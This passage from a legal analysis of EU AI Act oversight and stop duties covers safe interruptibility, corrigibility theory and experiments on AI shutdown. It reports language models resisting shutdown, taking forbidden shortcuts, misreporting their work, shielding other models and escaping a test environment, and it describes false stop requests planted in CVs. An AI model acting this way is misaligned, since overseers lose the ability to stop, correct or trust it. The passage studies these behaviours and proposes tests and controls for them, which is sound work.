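Nannini and colleagues would bar high-risk agents from the market if their drift cannot be traced. Two of their citations to the Act are wrong, though neither error damages their argument. They cite Article 14(4) for the rule that oversight must be commensurate with a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, but that rule is in Article 14(3), which does not mention adaptiveness. They also cite Article 15(4) for resistance to unauthorised use, which Article 15(5) covers.

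The argument is strong if "untraceable" means that the provider cannot detect the drift, partly because the provider then cannot give the overseer an accurate account of the agent's limits. It is much weaker if the provider can measure the drift but not explain what caused it, since the Act requires monitoring, logs and adequate accuracy but not a causal account of every change. Nannini and colleagues themselves cite a study of multi-agent systems that found drift measurable, although it did not grow linearly and current monitoring tools were not designed to catch it.

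An agent can also change itself in ways that are easy to trace. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes keeping the model's weights fixed and allowing changes only to the "harness", meaning the instructions, the logic for using tools and the checks the agent runs. Each change is then a text edit with a recorded cause and test result, and restoring the earlier text undoes it. Akhtyamov argues that a fixed list of permitted edits and a fixed rule for accepting them make the changes "pre-determined" under Article 43(4).

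That seems right for a short list of changes, such as moving a threshold between 15% and 50%, because the provider can test every setting beforehand. It is less convincing for a language model that rewrites its own instructions in free text, because no provider could assess everything it might write. A provider that fixes the procedure for accepting changes has still not determined the changes themselves.

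So the claim holds for agents whose drift goes undetected, but it does not exclude every agent that learns. It may still exclude many, because monitoring detects only the changes that somebody thought to measure. Akhtyamov's own design, for example, has no check for bias because its test data contain no protected characteristics.

### How interventions become training data

A system that learns from its results can also learn from being overridden or stopped. It may then learn to avoid the intervention while keeping the behaviour that prompted it.

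*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the paper's example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. When the robot goes outside, it rains half the time, and someone has to shut it down and carry it indoors. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it learns to stay inside, though nobody intended to teach it that.

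An example with numbers from one of their proofs shows how little it takes. Suppose the robot earns 0.9 for each step of work indoors. It earns 1 for going outside and 1 for each step of work there, except that an interrupted step earns 0. The robot weights each step's reward half as much as the previous step's.

- Working outside with no interruptions is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.
- Staying inside is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
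- If someone interrupts at least half of the time outside, going out is worth at most 1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 1.75, even if no interruption ever follows the first opportunity for one.

A robot that treats interruptions as part of its task will therefore stay inside, and nobody will need to interrupt it again. An overseer who looked only at the number of interruptions would think the robot had improved.

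Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Let *I* be 1 when someone gives the signal to interrupt and 0 otherwise, and let *θ* be the probability that the signal takes effect. The agent follows the interruption policy (standing still, for example) with probability *θI* and its own policy otherwise. An agent is safely interruptible if, whatever the interruptions, *θ* can be raised towards 1 over time in a way that still lets the agent's own policy approach the best one for a world without interruptions.

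Whether an algorithm passes can depend on one term in its calculations. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of estimates *Q* of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the *best* next action.
- Sarsa: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the next action the agent *actually* takes.

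When a person forces the next action, Sarsa includes the forced action in its target, so the interruption lowers the value of the earlier decision to go outside. Q-learning uses the best available action in its target even if a person prevented it, so going outside keeps its value of 2. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the target with one the agent's own policy would have chosen.

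The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the interruptions cannot always succeed from the start. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, a press of the button works with probability *θ* = 1 − 1/log *t* after *t* steps, so about one press in 14 would still have no effect after a million steps. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) likewise notes that the method works only if this kind of parameter changes slowly enough. Other permitted schedules fail less often, but Article 14(4)(e) calls for a stop that the overseer can rely on. A provider would need a separate cut-off that works every time, and the proof doesn't cover a learner under such a cut-off. The simplest solution is to finish the learning before release, because the agent then cannot learn to avoid the button.

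Interruption is more complicated when several agents are learning. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that interrupting individual agents can change the joint policy that a central server learns for all of them.

These results do not carry over directly to language-model agents. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses methods that adjust the policy directly, without a table of values, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Safe interruptibility also covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility* (2017), classes it as one part of corrigibility because an agent might resist being stopped for other reasons.

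The system in Akhtyamov's experiment is closer to an office agent, although it is simulated and contains no language model. A program screens credit cases and flags suspicious ones. Analysts review every flag but only 5% of the cases it clears, so they see nearly all the false alarms and few of the misses. Then the rules change and the program starts to flag too many cases. Other software proposes repairs and accepts any that reduce the errors analysts can see.

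It accepted 550 changes, of which 309 made the screening worse. In 49 of 90 runs, the final program missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs, it missed 80% of those cases on average, while its false-alarm rate was as low as a correctly updated program's. The analysts had corrected the flags accurately, and the program had learned to raise fewer of them.

Akhtyamov then added a gate that tested each proposal on past cases with known answers. It accepted a change only if the improvement was statistically significant and no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers became wrong. The gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and Akhtyamov checked the accepted ones and found none harmful. Akhtyamov acknowledges that this check was weak because its cases came from the same source as the gate's. The contrast with the ungated version is better evidence that the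 gate works.

The recruitment agent could go wrong in the same way. If it learns from the recruiter's overrides, and the recruiter sees only applications near the cut-off, it can reduce overrides by scoring doubtful applicants well below the cut-off. Article 15(4) arguably covers this loop, because the agent's scores determine which corrections it later learns from. A provider should not treat a falling override rate as a measure of success, and should draw some of the training data from applications chosen at random.

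### Returning to an assessed version

Nannini and colleagues want providers, at a minimum, to save the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, continuously compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and automatically detect when it moves past a threshold. Providers would also need a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification. In their compliance questions for recruitment software, Punzi and colleagues ask for the date of each relevant change, the person responsible and the justification.

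For the recruitment agent, the provider could write 100 pairs of test applications, identical except that one in each pair has a career break. Suppose the assessed version treats the two applications differently in three pairs. The technical documentation could then set two limits, for which the numbers here are invented. If the agent treats six pairs unequally, the software alerts the recruiter, who reads more of the applications with career breaks. If it treats ten pairs unequally, the software blocks the current version and loads the last assessed one. At 14.4 seconds per application, the test takes 48 minutes and could run each evening before the agent starts work.

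In week five, seven pairs differ, and the recruiter gets a message. In week eight, 12 differ, so that night's applications go to the assessed version. The agent's overall accuracy might have stayed the same. Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish changes that break the assessed limits, which call for escalation, from smaller changes that users need to know about because they affect how far to trust the system. The two limits follow this distinction.

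Setting the limits involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. One of Akhtyamov's variants starts a repair only when false alarms run five percentage points above normal for two consecutive batches of 500 cases. The recruitment agent would need four hours, half the night, to process those 1,000 applications. A strict limit can also block good changes. In the hardest of Akhtyamov's scenarios, the 0.5% tolerance blocked the correct repair in five of ten runs, while a 1% tolerance allowed it in all ten without admitting any harmful changes.

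Someone also has to keep the test answers up to date. When Akhtyamov's gate checked proposals against the old rules, it rejected all 8,490, including 470 that were exactly the correct repair. If an employer drops its degree requirement but doesn't update the test set, the software will treat the right response as drift and undo it.

Restoring only the weights of an earlier version leaves the agent's notes in place, but restoring everything would also delete the recruiter's instruction that experience need not be continuous. The provider should therefore store people's corrections separately from what the agent has learned. It also needs to test the old model with such corrections before restoring it, because otherwise nobody will have assessed the combination. If the assessed version had the fault from the beginning, going back to it won't remove the fault, and the employer has to keep the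 agent switched off until the provider has corrected it.

The provider may not hold a copy of the whole system. Many agents call a language model that runs on another company's servers, and Akhtyamov concedes that keeping the harness fixed does not protect against changes to that model. An employer could restore last month's instructions, memory and tools exactly and still get different scores. To guard against this, the provider would need a contract that keeps the assessed model version available and to rerun the 100 pairs before letting the agent restart.

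## Systems that resist being stopped

Returning to an assessed version only helps if the agent stops when told to. In tests since 2025, some language models have kept working after being told to stop. The stop duty may require only a control that works whatever the model does, or it may also require a system that does not resist being stopped. Under the second reading, the provider would need evidence of how its model responds.

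### Recital 73

Article 14(4)(e) requires that the overseer be able to interrupt the system, but sets no standard for how readily the system must comply. Recital 73 comes closer, calling for measures to guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and "is responsive to the human operator".

A recital has no binding force. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the provisions of an EU law. But courts use recitals to interpret open wording, such as the requirement of effective oversight in Article 14(1). Recital 73 can therefore support a reading of Article 14, but it cannot add a duty.

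Like the stop duty, the recital applies to the whole system, not just the model inside it. If the program stops carrying out the model's instructions after the recruiter presses stop, the system has responded to its operator even though the model has not. A constraint that the system cannot override is also easier to build outside the model than to train into it, because training can fail in situations nobody tested.

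### Corrigibility

Researchers use the word "corrigibility" for the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the definition that Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong gave in 2015. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
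- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

The stop duty relates most directly to whether a system tolerates shutdown. Deception is more relevant to point (a) of Article 14(4), because an overseer who receives false reports cannot monitor the system properly.

An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without any fear of death, because it cannot finish the job once it is off. Suppose the recruitment agent aims only to process as many applications as possible. It has finished 750 of the 2,000 and expects a 30% chance that the recruiter will press stop now. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect to process 0.3 × 750 + 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,625 applications. If it could cut the chance of being stopped to 10%, it could expect to process 1,875.

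The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, which is why philosophers call staying in operation a "convergent" instrumental goal. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that these can outweigh the benefit of continuing. A recruitment agent that aims both to process applications and to obey the recruiter might stop at once when told to. Whether it does depends on how much weight it gives each goal, which can't be determined from the general argument.

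### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) describes an agent that has an incentive to let a person switch it off, because it aims to satisfy that person's preferences but is unsure what they are.

Suppose it is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
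- Switch itself off: 0.
- Let the person decide. Someone who always judges correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent does best by leaving the decision to the person, because the person has information the agent lacks. But people make mistakes, and if the person decides wrongly at a rate *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4.

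More generally, if the agent assigns probability *p* to the action being good, deferring beats acting only while the human's error rate *e* is below 1 − *p*. An agent that is 95% sure will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. The reason to defer therefore weakens as the agent becomes more confident, even if the confidence is misplaced. The recruiter most needs to stop the agent when it is confident and wrong, for example when it marks down candidates for career breaks.

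A single error rate also combines two different mistakes, allowing bad actions and blocking good ones. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment let through about 86% of dangerous commands. With an overseer who missed as many, deferring would be worth about 2.5 if the overseer never blocked a good action, and about 1.9 if the overseer blocked one in ten. In this model, oversight can be so poor that the agent has no reason to accept it.

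The game works better as an argument for a certain design than as a description of current agents, because developers do not build language models to calculate the value of deferring in this way.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, poses the harder problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that always did what people wanted would qualify, but *The Shutdown Problem* argues that such agents have proved difficult to create, and that it would be hard to tell whether anyone had succeeded without a much better understanding of models' internals.

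Thornley's first theorem concerns agents that have consistent preferences, plan by working backwards from what they expect to do later, and care only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what will happen afterwards. The recruitment agent that counts only finished applications prefers the button unpressed, because it prefers 2,000 finished applications to 750.

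As Perez explains in *The Law of Stop*, Thornley's other theorems show that some of the qualities that make an agent useful can strengthen this incentive. An agent that discriminates finely between outcomes will more often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. A patient agent will also sacrifice something now to influence the button later. In the example, the agent would give up as many as 250 applications to lower the chance of a press to 10%.

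Thorstad replies that the theorem describes agents nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something foul it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to. A request to stop gives an agent evidence that continuing may do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also not be indifferent between obeying the request and ignoring it.

That is a good answer for an agent that cares about people's wishes, but a provider still has to find out whether its own agent does. Thorstad also asks whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions could lead to an existential catastrophe, which is a different question from the one in Article 14. The Act covers much smaller harms. An agent that would stop before causing such a catastrophe might still send another 50 rejections after a recruiter tells it to stop.

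Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. A recruitment agent trained this way would prefer 750 well-scored applications to 750 badly scored ones, but would have no preference between stopping after 750 and finishing all 2,000. Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained agents in simple grid games to behave roughly like this. Thorstad objects that these agents choose at random between shorter and longer runs, even when a longer run would let them collect far more.

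In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer suggests giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. According to *The Law of Stop*, a weak system could not reach that goal and would do its assigned work instead, while a system able to defeat its containment would shut itself down. This might protect people from a very powerful system, but a business would not want an agent that always has a reason to stop before its work is finished.

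### Palisade's experiment and the wording of instructions

Palisade Research, a US nonprofit, ran the best-known test of whether language models accept shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. *The Law of Stop* puts the number of trials at more than 100,000.

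Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. An instruction to allow shutdown in the user's message lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction explicitly applied even to an unfinished task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

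Most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally rank above the user's messages. Some resisted up to 97% of the time. This matters for Article 14 because a provider would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

Critics argue that the models were confused about their instructions and not trying to preserve themselves. The researchers had asked them both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Thorstad cites work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Those three models complied even when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them.

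BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week student project, reproduced both findings on a smaller scale with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction and in none of 100 with DeepMind's clearer wording. Seeing no resistance in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Palisade replied with further tests. Futurism reported that clearer wording lowered resistance in these tests but "often does not eliminate it". CleanTechnica (2025) reported that models resisted far more often when told they would never run again, and that Palisade thought ambiguous wording could not fully explain the resistance.

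The evidence supports the critics on the main point. If a few words can cut a model's rate of resisting shutdown from about 90% to nearly zero, the experiment is weak evidence of a general drive to survive. But for the stop duty, the cause matters less than the result, since an agent that carries on because its instructions conflict has still not stopped. The cause does affect the remedy, because a provider can fix an ambiguous instruction, though it cannot foresee every conflict between the employer's wish to finish by morning and the recruiter's order to stop.

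### Tests of newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested seven more recent models in October 2026. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing software work and observed the model's next response. Each model faced six versions of the request at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials across the seven models. In the main tests, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

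The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work. The command-line results show how much the conditions mattered. The last column is from a separate test, in which the agent read a file or search result containing a planted, false stop request.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a false request |
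|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop requests carried no signature, models that rarely obeyed false requests often ignored genuine ones, and some of the most obedient models readily obeyed false ones. An applicant could put a false request in a CV and, if the recruitment agent obeyed it, halt the screening of everyone else. A provider that trained its agent to obey every message containing the word "stop" would increase this risk.

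In the recordings of real developers, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request's signature was genuine. Some models gave finishing the task first as their reason. When the request mentioned that the computing budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 in one case treated this as a reason to work faster.

The wording again mattered, though not always in the expected direction. In the same recordings, the failure rate was 2.7% for a plain request to stop now and 0.3% for a message that someone had cancelled the task. For Qwen, the plain request failed in 18.2% of trials.

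On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most models that failed to stop continued working without refusing. An alert triggered only by refusals would miss most failures, so a provider has to check what the agent does after a request to stop.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied a wider set of behaviours. It put ten models in simulated workplaces where a shortcut, usually a forbidden one, would help them finish the job. The shortcut meant interfering with maintenance or shutdown controls in some of the seven tasks and using someone else's money or account in others, so the overall rate does not measure shutdown resistance alone.

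The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17% of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210.

In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they could not continue cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. This suggests that letting the recruitment agent record a night's work as unfinished, without counting that as a failure, would be a simple way to give it less reason to push past a limit.

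Models may also try to prevent other models from being shut down, as they did in research reported by Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A provider that uses one model to supervise another should therefore test whether the supervisor stops the agent when it should.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on how well they measured what they claimed to and whether their results would carry over to real use. They judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study scored highly on carrying over to real use. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it excludes those tested in *ShutdownMod*, but both newer experiments also used simulations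 or replays.

### What developers train for

Some leading developers say they want their models to accept correction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Claude may object through legitimate channels but should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, bars models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own.

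These documents describe the companies' aims. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had low failure rates when a signature was available, which fits those aims, but Fable 5's 23% failure rate without a signature shows how much the result depends on the set-up. A recruitment software firm that builds on either model cannot treat the developer's document as evidence about its own agent. Qwen's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 11.7% between two sets of software tasks, and recruitment differs from both sets more than they differ from each other.

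The developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they manage severe risks, offer less. Perez's *The Law of Stop* compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and finds that none treats the ability to interrupt a system as a design commitment or provides for halting a model that is already running.

### A working control or an accepting system

The simplest reading of Article 14(4)(e) is that an external stop, which shuts down the agent's program and cuts off its accounts, is enough even if the model tends to resist being stopped. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez similarly argues from the experiments that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, which must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. Nannini and colleagues also want providers to enforce limits on an agent's permissions outside the language model.

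In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were, which shows that an external stop can work without the agent's cooperation. But the agents had already left the environment meant to contain them. How well an external stop works therefore depends on how well the provider knows where the agent can act.

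The argument for requiring evidence about the model combines three articles. Article 9 obliges providers to identify and manage "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Given the published experiments, a provider could hardly claim not to have foreseen that an agent might ignore a stop request. Nannini and colleagues also list evasion of oversight resulting from reinforcement learning among the specific problems that agents pose for human oversight.

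Article 14 adds that oversight must be effective, and Article 15 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from its interaction with people. It also covers outsiders' attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, which would include a false stop request in a CV.

None of these provisions requires a model that accepts being stopped. Article 9 lets the provider address a risk through design, and an external stop is a design measure. If the control is outside the agent's reach, the provider can meet the stop duty even with a model that would refuse every request to stop. Requiring proof that the model would comply would add a condition that Article 14(4)(e) does not contain, and on the evidence so far, nobody could fully provide that proof.

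But the provider needs evidence about the model wherever oversight depends on the model's cooperation. If the recruiter can stop the agent only by typing a message, a 3.6% failure rate means about one stop request in 28 would fail. The controlled stop has the same weakness if the model itself must release a calendar slot and delete an unsent invitation before it halts.

An agent's cooperation also matters before anyone tries to stop it. In *Instrumental Choices*, some agents gave false accounts of their work, and one described a transfer of funds as approved when it was not. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not regard these false accounts as proof of deliberate deception. Still, a recruiter who relies on the agent's own summary may see no reason to press a working stop button. The evidence required should therefore increase with the number of oversight tasks the provider leaves to the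 model.

### What a conformity assessment could test

Under Article 9(8), the provider of the recruitment agent must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance, so it has to set its own pass mark. It could cover both the control and the model's behaviour with the following tests:

- Replace the model with a simple program that never stops issuing instructions, then press the stop button at 100 random moments. Any email, booking or database entry that gets through afterwards is a failure. The result cannot depend on the model's willingness to stop, because the model is not there.
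- Give security testers the same accounts and permissions as the agent, and check whether they can change the stop control, the logs or the restart settings.
- Put the real model back and replay 50 recorded nights, inserting six differently worded stop requests at ten points in each. Count a request as successful only if the agent takes no further action on the applications.
- Plant false stop requests in CVs and count how often the agent obeys them.
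- Block a permitted step, such as access to the calendar, and check whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a forbidden way round it.
- Compare the agent's account of each night with the email server and the database.

The 50 replayed nights would produce 3,000 requests. If the agent stopped every time and the trials were independent, the provider could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 0.1%. Requests inserted into the same night are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be greater. The provider should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, because the results apply only to the combination of model, instructions and permissions it tested.

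Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their replays measure what an agent does once a request arrives, but not whether it would discourage someone from making one. Running more trials would not show this. Their tests also cover only the goals that agents receive in their instructions, and an agent that had acquired some other goal in training might behave differently.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark tasks scored 0.95 or more. Replays of real developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. Recordings of real nights would therefore test the recruitment agent better than invented applicants would, as long as the provider has a lawful basis for using the candidates'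 data.

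## General-purpose models and agents outside the high-risk category

The recruitment software firm has to test its stop control because its agent is a high-risk system. A firm that sells an agent for answering email or writing software has no such duty, whatever the agent can delete or send. Even if Article 14 had already applied, it would not have covered the OpenClaw agent that worked through Summer Yue's inbox, the Replit agent that deleted a live database or the Claude model that ran a vending machine.

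Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that agents are not necessarily high-risk systems. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose rather than its capabilities, and Annex III's eight areas do not include programming, office correspondence or private errands. An agent with permission to delete all of a company's files can therefore fall outside Article 14, even though a simple program that ranks CVs is covered. Some providers voluntarily build in controls. For example, Claude Code stops and asks its user after three blocked actions in a row, but Anthropic is free to remove this rule.

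Other parts of the Act do apply to these agents. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots and other interactive systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This helps someone who receives an agent's message, but it gives nobody the power to stop the agent.

### When a general-purpose agent becomes high-risk

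An agent that can do almost any office task is hard to classify by its use. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A provider might therefore hope to avoid the high-risk rules by not mentioning recruitment in any of these.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make it difficult to keep general-purpose agents outside the high-risk category. Their general principles do not mention agents, but they contain a rule for general-purpose systems that would cover many of them. Under this rule, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service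 is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use.

Suppose two firms sell office agents with the same model and tools. One advertises its agent as an assistant for every task in the company and shows it ranking CVs in a demonstration video, but prohibits employment decisions in its terms of service. The other sells its agent for scheduling and invoices, and excludes staff selection in its contract, instructions and advertising. Under the draft, only the first agent is high-risk.

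Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules, which could bring in the providers and deployers of chatbots and agentic systems. The expansion may be smaller in practice, because providers can avoid it by writing consistent exclusions for high-risk uses, and large providers have lawyers who will write them.

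The draft is also legally weak because it uses foreseeability to decide what a provider intended when the provider has not said, even though it distinguishes a system's intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose. A provider could answer that Article 3(12) refers to uses it has specified, and that saying nothing about a use does not specify it. This defence would be weak for a firm that advertises its agent for every task, since that specifies recruitment too, but stronger for a firm that only lists its agent's functions.

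Human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category, but Hogan Lovells notes that it can help a provider show that an exemption applies, for instance because the system only improves work a person has already finished. In employment, though, a system can be high-risk without making the decision itself if the human decision-maker relies significantly on its output, so even an office agent that only suggests a shortlist can qualify.

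Small differences between office tasks can change whether an agent is high-risk. On Hogan Lovells' reading of the draft, an agent that assigns work by availability falls outside the high-risk category, while one that considers workers' punctuality falls inside it. A tool that only checks professional accreditations against an official register may qualify for an exemption. A general office agent could do all three tasks, and a single feature could make the whole system high-risk.

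The European Commission's page for the guidelines lists only the draft of 19 May, which was open for comment until 23 June. National authorities and providers therefore have an indication of how the Commission reads Article 6, but not its final position.

### When the user becomes the provider

If an employer uses the second firm's agent to screen applicants anyway, the duties may pass to the employer. Article 25(1) treats a deployer or other third party as the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The employer would then have to ensure that its own overseer can override and stop the agent, even though another company wrote the software.

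Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the 2026 amendment to the Act, the original provider in such a case must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use.

The same exclusion thus keeps the original firm's agent out of the high-risk category and frees that firm from helping a customer who ignores the exclusion. The employer could still add some of the controls Article 14 requires by holding the agent's rejections in an outbox and keeping the power to revoke its accounts. Documenting the agent's accuracy or the model's limits would be much harder without the original firm's help.

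That result is defensible if the exclusion warns employers against using the system for recruitment and they choose a product built for it instead. But the exclusion is easy to ignore. A recruiter can turn a scheduling agent into a screening agent by typing one sentence, possibly without the employer or the original firm noticing. It is unclear whether one employee's instruction changes a system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could answer this.

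### What providers of models owe

Article 14 does not apply to a language model on its own, because a model alone is not an AI system under the Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

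Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and whose risks could spread widely through the products built on them and significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

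The Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Requiring signatories to consider this risk is the closest the rules for models come to the stop duty, and the definition covers much of what researchers mean by a lack of corrigibility.

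According to Gardhouse and colleagues, signatories must test models in conditions that bring out what they can do, including with tools and as part of larger systems. Tests should therefore show how a model behaves over a sequence of actions as well as how it answers a single question. Signatories must also consider whether a model keeps adapting or colludes with other AI systems.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. That judgment must include a safety margin for uncertainty and for improvements in the model's abilities. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce them before proceeding. It may have to hold back the model, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it.

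The Commission can also intervene. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists three powers that took effect on 2 August 2026: demanding documentation (Article 91), running its own evaluations (Article 92) and requesting corrective measures (Article 93). Under Article 93(1)(c), the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

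| | Override and stop duties | Rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | A high-risk system in use | A model, whichever systems contain it |
| Who can intervene | The overseer | The provider, or the Commission through the provider |
| A single bad output | The overseer can disregard, override or reverse it | No equivalent |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure for the running system | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
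| Reason needed | None in Article 14 | An unacceptable systemic risk or a breach of the rules |
| Time needed | As long as the overseer takes to act | As long as an assessment or formal procedure takes |
| Condition afterwards | A safe state | No requirement |
| In force | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

The powers over models are broader but less precise than the duties in Article 14. Shutting off a model on its provider's servers would also halt agents that were working properly, perhaps partway through a task. Withdrawing a model does not stop copies that people have already downloaded.

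The rules for models would also not help the unfairly rejected applicants with career breaks, because an employer's faulty screening is unlikely to count as a systemic risk at EU level. Only the override duty gives someone the power to correct an individual decision.

### Whether the model rules are enough

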